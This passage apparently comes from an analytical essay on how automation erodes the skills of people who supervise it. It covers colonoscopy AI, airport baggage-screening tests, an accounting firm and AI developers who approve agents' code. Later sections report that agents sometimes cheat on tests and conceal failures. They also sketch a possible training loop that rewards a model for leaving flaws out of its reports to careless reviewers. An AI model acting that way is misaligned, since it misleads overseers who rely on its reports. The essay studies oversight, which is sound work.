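Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A bad habit might fade after doctors stop using AI, and an average over the whole last phase could hide a decline in its first weeks. However, the Japanese doctors had AI in only half their rooms, much like the Polish doctors, and showed no decline.

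The outcome measure may matter too. AI mainly helps doctors find tiny adenomas, so doctors who have come to rely on it may also miss mainly tiny ones. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not show such a loss. The number of advanced adenomas did not change in Poland, which fits this idea, but Budzyń and colleagues did not report detection by size.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little chance to become dependent on AI, because they found no more polyps with it than without it. Some doctors found the system's sound signal disturbing. Support agents who ignored their assistant's suggestions likewise worked no differently when the assistant broke down.

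Chance could account for much of the disagreement between the studies. The odds ratios for experienced doctors were 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway. If the true ratios were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, according to a rough comparison that ignores the studies' different outcomes. Together, the studies are compatible with a small loss among experienced doctors or with none. They give little support to a loss as large as 6 points wherever doctors use AI.

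### When the gain outweighs the loss

Even if the Polish loss is real, AI could still improve detection overall, depending on how often doctors work without it. Let *g* be the percentage points that AI adds when it is on, *c* the points that doctors lose when it is off, and *q* the share of colonoscopies they do without it. The average change is

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *c*,

which is negative when *q* is greater than *g* / (*g* + *c*).

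In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) found a gain of 12.5 points at four Danish centres that alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without. As an illustration, we can combine this gain with the 6-point loss from Poland, although the populations differ. Average detection would then fall only if doctors did more than about 68% of colonoscopies without AI. At 70%, for example, the gain would add 3.75 points to the average and the loss would subtract 4.2.

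Some trials have found much smaller gains, especially where detection was already high. One trial with 1,373 participants, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, found adenomas in 54.7% of people examined with AI and 53.9% of those examined without it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* also found no clear benefit among highly experienced doctors. If AI adds only 2 percentage points, average detection falls once doctors do more than 25% of colonoscopies without it.

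These thresholds hold only if the gain is measured from the doctors' original skill level. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about trials, the comparison doctors had already lost some skill, and part of the apparent gain only makes up for that loss.

| Gain reported in a trial | Threshold if the comparison doctors had lost nothing | Threshold if they had already lost 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 68% | 52% |
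| 2 points | 25% | Detection falls even if AI is always on |

The Danish and Polish patients also differed. Without AI, doctors in Denmark found adenomas in 46.6% of patients, and 40% of the patients had come because a screening test found blood in their stool. AI raised the detection rate by 27% in relative terms. Applied to the original Polish rate, the same relative gain would be 7.6 percentage points, and the first threshold would be 56% instead of 68%.

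Every patient with an adenoma also counts equally in these sums. In Denmark, most of the additional adenomas found with AI were 5 millimetres or smaller, and doctors found about as many large ones with AI as without. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cases of bowel cancer or deaths from it. A hospital's detection rate could therefore rise or fall by several percentage points with little effect on patients' health.

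### Lost feedback, lost practice or lower vigilance

Lost feedback is unlikely to have caused the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate. They got hardly any feedback on missed polyps before AI arrived, so they had little of it to lose, and three months is a short time for a lack of feedback to undo decades of experience.

Lack of practice is only slightly more likely to be the explanation. On days without AI, the doctors still performed 648 diagnostic colonoscopies in about three months, compared with 795 before AI was introduced. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill so quickly, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

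Lower vigilance fits better. Troya and colleagues found that when the software was on, people's eyes travelled less across the screen and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for boxes instead of searching. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more favourable reading, that doctors who can rely on the boxes shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel.

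But the eye-tracking experiment measured what people do while the software is running. To explain the Polish result, the habit would have to persist on days when doctors knew no box would appear. Budzyń and colleagues had no eye-tracking data and no record of how long the doctors spent searching, so their study can't show whether this happened. If AI caused the fall, lower vigilance is the most plausible of the three explanations, but the data can't establish that AI was the cause.

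Both letters recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. That would keep doctors searching for themselves, but they wouldn't find out what they had missed. A box that appeared a few seconds late might show them, because a doctor who had already started to move on would know she had overlooked something. None of these studies tested a delayed box.

AI can also give doctors feedback on how they search. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial of a system that tracked doctors' eyes and guided their gaze towards the edges of the screen. Doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with this guidance and 39.2% without it, a gain about as large as the one from boxes in Denmark. They still had to recognise each polyp themselves, as chess players did when alerted only that a good move existed. It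 is unknown whether they would keep looking at the edges without the guidance.

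## Airport baggage screening: giving reviewers the feedback their work lacks

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of bags and decide which need a closer look. Very few bags contain a bomb or a gun, and a screener who clears one that does will probably never find out. Like doctors who overlook a polyp, screeners get almost no feedback on their mistakes from the job itself. People who check the output of a good AI system are in a similar position, because most of what they see is correct and a mistake they miss may go unnoticed for months.

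Many airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of bags, so that screeners find out when they miss one. Research on this practice gives some idea of how planted errors could help people who supervise AI.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for target objects in simulated baggage screening. The share of targets they missed was about four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe describes a similar experiment with X-ray images of luggage in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% did.

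Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a Boston hospital's ordinary work. They spread them over nine months so that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. They knew the second session was a study, but one would expect people to take more care with what seem to be real patients.

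The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which Buser (2023) sets out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a threat from a harmless object, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before reporting a threat.

Suppose a screener judges how suspicious each bag looks on a scale where harmless bags average 0 and bags with threats average 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she stops every bag above 1.25, she misses 11% of the threats and stops 11% of the harmless bags. If she raises the cutoff to 2.0 because threats are rare, she misses 31% of the threats but stops only 2% of the harmless bags. Most passengers would prefer the higher cutoff, although her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell threats from harmless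 bags, is the same at both.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "no" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the true average may be lower.

The shift was also larger in experiments where researchers told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms a correct "no", which probably strengthens people's expectation that there is nothing to find. In some experiments, researchers exaggerated how many targets people had missed, and people became more willing to say "yes". A reviewer of AI output who hears that she was right 99 times in 100 might therefore become less watchful, and she may need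 to hear mainly about her misses.

### When a better AI leaves fewer errors

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 pieces of AI output and misses errors at the same rates as the volunteers in Wolfe's luggage experiment.

| Share of output with an error | Errors before review | Share she misses | Errors she catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 200 | 40% | 120 | 80 |

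The reviewer misses twice the share of errors with the better AI, but far fewer errors get through. More would get through only if the share she misses grew by a larger factor than the number of errors shrank. A reviewer who used to miss 20% of errors can at worst miss all of them, which is five times the share. So if the better AI makes less than a fifth as many errors, fewer will get through even if she catches none.

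A small improvement in the AI could let more errors through. If errors fell from 5% to 4% of the output while the share the reviewer missed rose from 30% to 40%, 160 errors per 10,000 items would get through instead of 150. The reviewer's miss rate probably wouldn't rise that much just because errors were rarer, but she might also relax because she had heard that the AI was better.

She would be least prepared if the better AI suddenly got worse. Suppose a faulty update made it err in half its output again. If she still missed 40% of the errors, 2,000 would get through, twice as many as with the weaker AI. She would presumably adjust after a while, but some damage would already have happened.

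The totals also don't separate common errors from rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game called Airport Scanner found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an AI stops making common mistakes, those that remain may be mainly unusual ones, which reviewers are worst at finding.

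### How threat image projection works

The airports' method is called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it worked at one European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*:

1. The system held a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats, with each item shown from four angles.
2. It merged a randomly chosen threat with the image of a real passenger's bag. It did this for 2.9% of bags, and the usual range is 1% to 4%.
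3. If the screener suspected a threat, she pressed a button, and the system immediately told her whether it had inserted one.
4. If it had, she examined the bag again without the fake. If it had not, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for explosives.
5. The system recorded each fake threat as a hit or a miss.

Such systems also notify screeners immediately when they miss a fake. The systems don't correct screeners' errors or do any of the searching, so screeners get feedback without losing any practice. But they get this feedback only on the fakes, not when they miss a real bomb.

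At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate (the share of fakes she finds) is too low must take extra training and pass a test before she can resume screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates.

### Whether planted threats improve detection

The evidence that projection makes screeners better is indirect. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over four years to above 90%, but there was no comparison group without projection. Screeners may have improved, but they may also have come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, so screeners had plenty of time to learn the rest.

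Laboratory experiments show that planted targets can counteract the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Volunteers searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback. Between these bags, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 bags, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback on those blocks. With the blocks added, volunteers missed no larger a share of the rare weapons than of the frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

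The method also seems to work with professionals. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth set. In other experiments, the benefit disappeared within a few dozen images.

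Chen and Howe tested planted targets as a replacement for a second reader. In one arrangement, two people independently searched each image for a letter T, which appeared in 4% of the images. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used to search extra images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. People got feedback only on the extra images. In both arrangements, other people checked some of the decisions. A second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours.

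Planting targets raised both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their result is less discouraging for airports or AI oversight. The groups were small, and planting was compared with adding a second reviewer. Making reviewers more willing to say "yes" can also be worthwhile, even without better sensitivity, if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

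Airports plant threats in a much smaller share of bags than these experiments did. Even with fakes in 1% to 4% of bags, threats are about as rare as in most of the experiments that found a low-prevalence effect. Projection may still help compared with having almost no threats, but it probably leaves much of the effect in place.

The kind of target matters too. In one of Wolfe's experiments, frequently showing one tool helped people find a rarer tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a rare gun. If this also holds for AI output, planting spelling mistakes in a financial report would do little to help a reviewer notice an invented figure.

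### How many planted threats it takes to judge one person

A screener who misses two fakes out of ten may be careless or may have had two difficult bags. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners to find out how many fakes are needed to judge a screener's performance. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for comparing groups, but decisions about an individual require at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

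| Reliability | Fakes needed, first half-year | Fakes needed, last half-year | Average over eight half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The numbers rose because most screeners eventually found nearly all the fakes, which made it harder to tell the screeners apart. In the last half-year, no screener saw enough fakes for a reliability of 0.9.

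With fakes in 2.9% of bags, a screener has to examine about 7,400 bags to see 214 of them. Someone who reviews 50 pieces of AI output a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would need about seven months of working days to see that many. The right number for people reviewing AI output could be quite different, since it depends on how much the reviewers vary and how hard the errors are to find. But a handful of planted errors is too few to judge fairly that one reviewer is worse than another.

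Screeners' scores on the fakes give some indication of how well they detect real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of those hidden in bags. Screeners whose hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

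### Images that look wrong

In an ethnographic study, screeners said they recognised some of the fakes because they looked artificial. This could teach them to look for signs of the software instead of signs of a bomb. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, a threat seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat was in an implausible place, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

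The flaws themselves seem to do little harm. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. The screeners found threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them about 6.5 percentage points more often. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so it raised the overall hit rate by about one percentage point. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find.

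Easy bags distorted the scores much more. When the researchers left out sparsely packed bags and trays, the hit rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes should not expect to find 90% of real bombs.

One solution is to plant an image of a whole bag, which staff can check for realism beforehand. This works only if the screener can't see that the bag on the belt is different. Evans and colleagues similarly planted complete mammograms, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. People who review AI output should be easier to test this way, because a planted document doesn't have to match a physical object.

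### Planting errors in AI output

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They may have missed so many partly because experts can reasonably disagree about how good a lesson is, but not about whether a bag contains a gun. The experiment didn't test whether finding planted errors made the experts better at finding errors. The programming course that planted bugs in students' code also left that question open.

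*Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in AI-written drafts, but the reviewer was also an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. It also checked more when the researchers told it errors were more common.

Checking less can be sensible, as the times in that experiment show. A lookup took 3 minutes, and an error that escaped added 10 hours. If 2% of drafts contain an error, leaving a draft unchecked adds 12 minutes on average, while checking it with nine lookups takes 27. Checking everything saves time only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If an escaped error added 100 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.45%. A reviewer who decides how much to check based on how often she finds errors may therefore check too little when errors are rare but have very serious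 consequences.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their own AI agents and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This would test the whole system, but it might give the reviewers little practice, since a flaw that a monitor catches and fixes may never reach them. To give reviewers regular feedback, a company would also have to plant some flaws after the monitors have finished, tell reviewers which ones they missed, and remove all the planted flaws before anyone uses the output.

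## Supervising automated work: an accounting firm and AI developers

Planted errors can show a reviewer what she missed, but she also has to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. People mostly learn that by doing the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes this practice away from the people who then have to supervise the machine.

### What an operator loses

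Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants that operators had once controlled by hand. Automation left the operators with two jobs, watching the automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator could move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner made it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator might be a beginner again. If the process swung when she took over, she would find that feedback hard to interpret, because either a fault in the plant or her own misjudged adjustment could have caused it. She would also need more skill than on an ordinary day, since something unusual had probably happened.

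Bainbridge also argued that people come to understand a plant only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills (never-skilling). The former manual operators also risked losing their skills (deskilling).

Automatic controls can also hide a fault while it develops. If a pipe starts to leak, a controller might keep the pressure normal by pumping harder, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches its limit. The controller is silently correcting a fault in the plant rather than a mistake by the operator, but it deprives her of information in much the same way. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

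Monitoring is also difficult because managers install an automatic system to make certain decisions better or faster than a person can, and then ask a person to check them. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". The person can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice on the job. She drew on earlier studies of operators and pilots, but did not test whether supervisors who kept practising did better than those who stopped.

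### Accountants who forgot how to do a task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when an accounting firm in northern Europe removed software that had done a task for its accountants. The researchers were interviewing staff about automation in general when several experienced accountants said they were struggling with that task. The researchers call the firm AccComp and the software FAMSyst.

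The task was to keep track of clients' buildings, machines and vehicles. These lose value every year, and the loss recorded in a company's accounts often differs from the loss in its tax return. For example, a €100,000 machine might lose €10,000 of its value in a year in the accounts and €25,000 for tax. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and follow it through later years. If nobody does, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

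Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. With FAMSyst, they entered each item's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures, tracked the differences and produced a report in the same layout as the tax form. Its makers updated it when the law changed. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports but now rarely did. One accountant, Sue, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

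The accountants gradually stopped paying attention. They rarely looked at FAMSyst's explanations of how it had processed the data. The firm had one employee keep up with the rules and teach the others, but an accountant called Amy often tuned out during that training. The accountants sent reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the office asked a question, another accountant, Mary, pasted in FAMSyst's suggested answer. The reports were right, so nobody noticed that the accountants were losing skill.

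In 2015 managers replaced FAMSyst with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The new system couldn't do this task, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The employee responsible for knowing the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. Amy said the accountants had hardly known that FAMSyst recorded them, or that anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker to correct the figures.

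The accountants didn't notice that the differences were missing, and people outside the firm found the errors first. This was a worse loss than forgetting how to calculate the differences. Under Ohlsson's theory, an accountant who had forgotten the calculation might still have noticed the omission.

### How the loss sustains itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a set of feedback loops. Doing the task attentively is slow but builds skill, which eventually makes the task easier, while software makes it easier immediately. When the software is reliable, people who depend on it become complacent and pay less attention, so their skill fades. The task then becomes harder for them to do or even to understand, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. Patients who make less effort as a rehabilitation robot does more of the work may be caught in a similar loop.

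In a second loop, FAMSyst improved the firm's performance, so managers saw no need to insist on training, and the accountants' skills faded further. John, the team leader, said nobody had recognised the danger while the software was in use.

The firm later rebuilt the skill. Accountants studied the tax rules and the FAMSyst manual, reconstructed the software's calculations from old files, and attended training that managers had now made compulsory. By mid-2017 they were clearly improving.

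The evidence comes from interviews, most of them held after the events, and only four employees had experienced the loss first-hand. Nobody tested their skills before or after FAMSyst, and there was no comparison group. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the software arrived, so they had probably never learned some of the skills they seemed to have lost.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting a system's errors from taking over when it fails. The accountants couldn't take over, but FAMSyst made hardly any errors, so the case can't show how many they would have caught.

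The firm got seven years of accurate reports for much less work. If it had kept the software, it might never have needed the skill, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing a skill is harmless when nobody needs it any more. But the accountants still needed theirs because they were answerable for the reports and their managers could withdraw the software without knowing how much of the work it did.

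### AI developers who no longer read the code

AI developers now rely on their own systems for much of their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures from two developers. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of 80% for his company in an interview.

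AI does a smaller but growing share of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved its work. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can fill that role without understanding the result. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths but, like Anthropic, publishes no measure of whether its staff understand the results.

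Some employees at AI companies say they have stopped following the details. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier, but that staff now had little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first had written. These three people were not a random sample, and nobody has published figures on how much code staff at either company read.

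Bodkin and colleagues looked for a measurable sign of the same change in public AI projects on GitHub. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. People still formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But by June 2026, the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its 2024 level for changes without signs of AI use and to 36% for changes with them.

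Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. But much of the fall may have come from the growth in code. Contributors who used AI submitted about three times as much of it, so a comment rate of 36% would leave the total number of comments roughly unchanged. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. If it is about right, reviewers were doing as much as before, but over three times as much code. The figures also describe public projects, and the companies' internal practices may differ.

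### Whether supervising agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue while the user is trying to get her own work done. She starts approving requests without much thought, and because she no longer does the task herself, she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge the agent's work.

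This combines two problems that need different remedies. A tired supervisor should recover after a break, but someone who has lost a skill needs practice. Rotating people between supervision tasks might therefore keep them alert without maintaining their skills.

The paper is a review and reports no new experiment. It gives good reason to think that people often supervise AI badly. In one study it cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite users' accounts of losing concentration and early evidence that people's brain connectivity was lower when they wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows that the same people became worse at supervising agents over months of doing it. Mitchell and colleagues infer that from research on automation and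 skill loss. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with an assistant did worse on questions about debugging, which fits the inference, but those programmers were learning a new library, not losing an old skill.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop that could also make the AI worse. Companies often train models on people's judgements of their output. If people approve work carelessly and the company counts each approval as a success, training may favour whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such output makes careful review less likely, which makes the next round of judgements even worse.

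An example with invented numbers shows why careless review matters. Suppose an agent's code contains a flaw, which its report can mention or omit. A careful reviewer reads the code, finds the flaw and rejects the work either way. A careless reviewer reads only the report. She approves the work every time if the report omits the flaw, and half the time if the report mentions it.

| Share of reviews that are careful | Approved when the report mentions the flaw | Approved when it doesn't |
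|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% |

Leaving out the flaw raises the approval rate by 5 percentage points when most reviews are careful and by 40 points when few are. In the second case, training a model on approvals would reward it much more for hiding its flaws.

Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this loop "potential", since they give no example of a company whose model went through it. They do cite evidence for some of the steps. For instance, people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and agents sometimes conceal their failures at tasks. Companies could weaken the loop by independently checking a sample of approvals. They also increasingly use AI judgements in training. That would reduce the effect of careless human approvals, but as Mitchell and colleagues note, it also leaves less human feedback to correct the model.

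One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for a person to read, whereas an agent takes a series of actions while the person tries to keep up. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Both replies are plausible, but only studies that follow supervisors over time could show whether people will adapt.

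### Whether AI can do the checking

A stronger objection is that people may not need these skills, because tests and other AI systems can check the work. Many developers already work this way. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a process where AI reviews changes automatically and people step in only in exceptional cases. Boredom doesn't affect a test suite, and people overlook many errors, especially rare ones. Bainbridge herself thought that people could not watch for rare faults for long and that automatic alarms had to detect them.

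The objection is convincing when a program can determine whether the work is right. A computer can check a sorting function on millions of lists, so it hardly matters whether the supervisor could have written the function. But someone has to decide what to test. The accountants could have tested every calculation in their new spreadsheets without discovering that an entire entry was missing. Agents also sometimes cheat on tests. And somebody has to notice when the checker stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

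Research often has no test of this kind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured whether AI models could judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four experienced researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

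In 60% of pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. These models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks for AI agents, so skill at those tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement of research.

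The comparison favours people in some respects. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Baig and colleagues also selected pairs on which the researchers had strong views. Before discussion and selection, the researchers' agreement was only 53%. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had little chance to think and no web search. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

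Still, these results are a reason not to let AI reviewers choose what to research for now. They are weak evidence about whether AI can find bugs, which is a different task. An AI company might reasonably let its engineers forget some details of programming while making sure that its researchers can still judge an experiment. No one knows whether researchers can keep that judgement if agents run all the experiments.

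### Testing what people understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that organisations should define a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, that people must keep to oversee AI. People below it can still approve the AI's work, but their approval no longer means much. Organisations would periodically test people without AI and take corrective action if they fell below the threshold.

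According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues do not say how to apply the threshold at a leading AI company. Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, is more specific:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it before telling the people responsible.
2. Those people attend a meeting at short notice. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer.
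3. Someone in the group must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the process. They need only good familiarity with the results, and nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the field doesn't know.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the group stops development, and the company holds back every release that depends on the work until auditors confirm that the gap has been closed.
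5. Repeated failures cost the unit its right to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. Individuals don't face discipline.

A similar question exposed the problem at the accounting firm. Carol, the head of the unit, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was told they came from the FAMSyst report. If she had asked while FAMSyst was still running, the firm could have retrained people before it removed the software.

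Auditors would check only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, the same chance requires 45 audits. This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, a true rate of 10% would look like 5%, and they would need 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access.

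Nobody has yet run such a trial. A team might cram before the meeting, though short notice should make that harder, and auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them. Competition could lead companies to weaken the standard. A team could also pass the audit and still miss errors, because explaining finished work is different from noticing a fault in it. Planting errors for the team to find would test that more directly.

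The audits might still change how people work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. A team that failed an audit would also learn that it had misunderstood something, which it might never discover by approving an agent's work.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't make clear how much the overseers have to understand.

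*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 does not require anyone to maintain the skill of doing the task without AI. Article 26 comes closer by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A person who has lost a skill arguably no longer has the necessary competence, but the Act sets no test of unaided skill and no schedule for practice, so an employer could comply while its overseers' skills faded. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out ordinary bookkeeping and software development, so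 Article 14 would generally not apply to the accountants' work or to an engineer who approves an agent's code.
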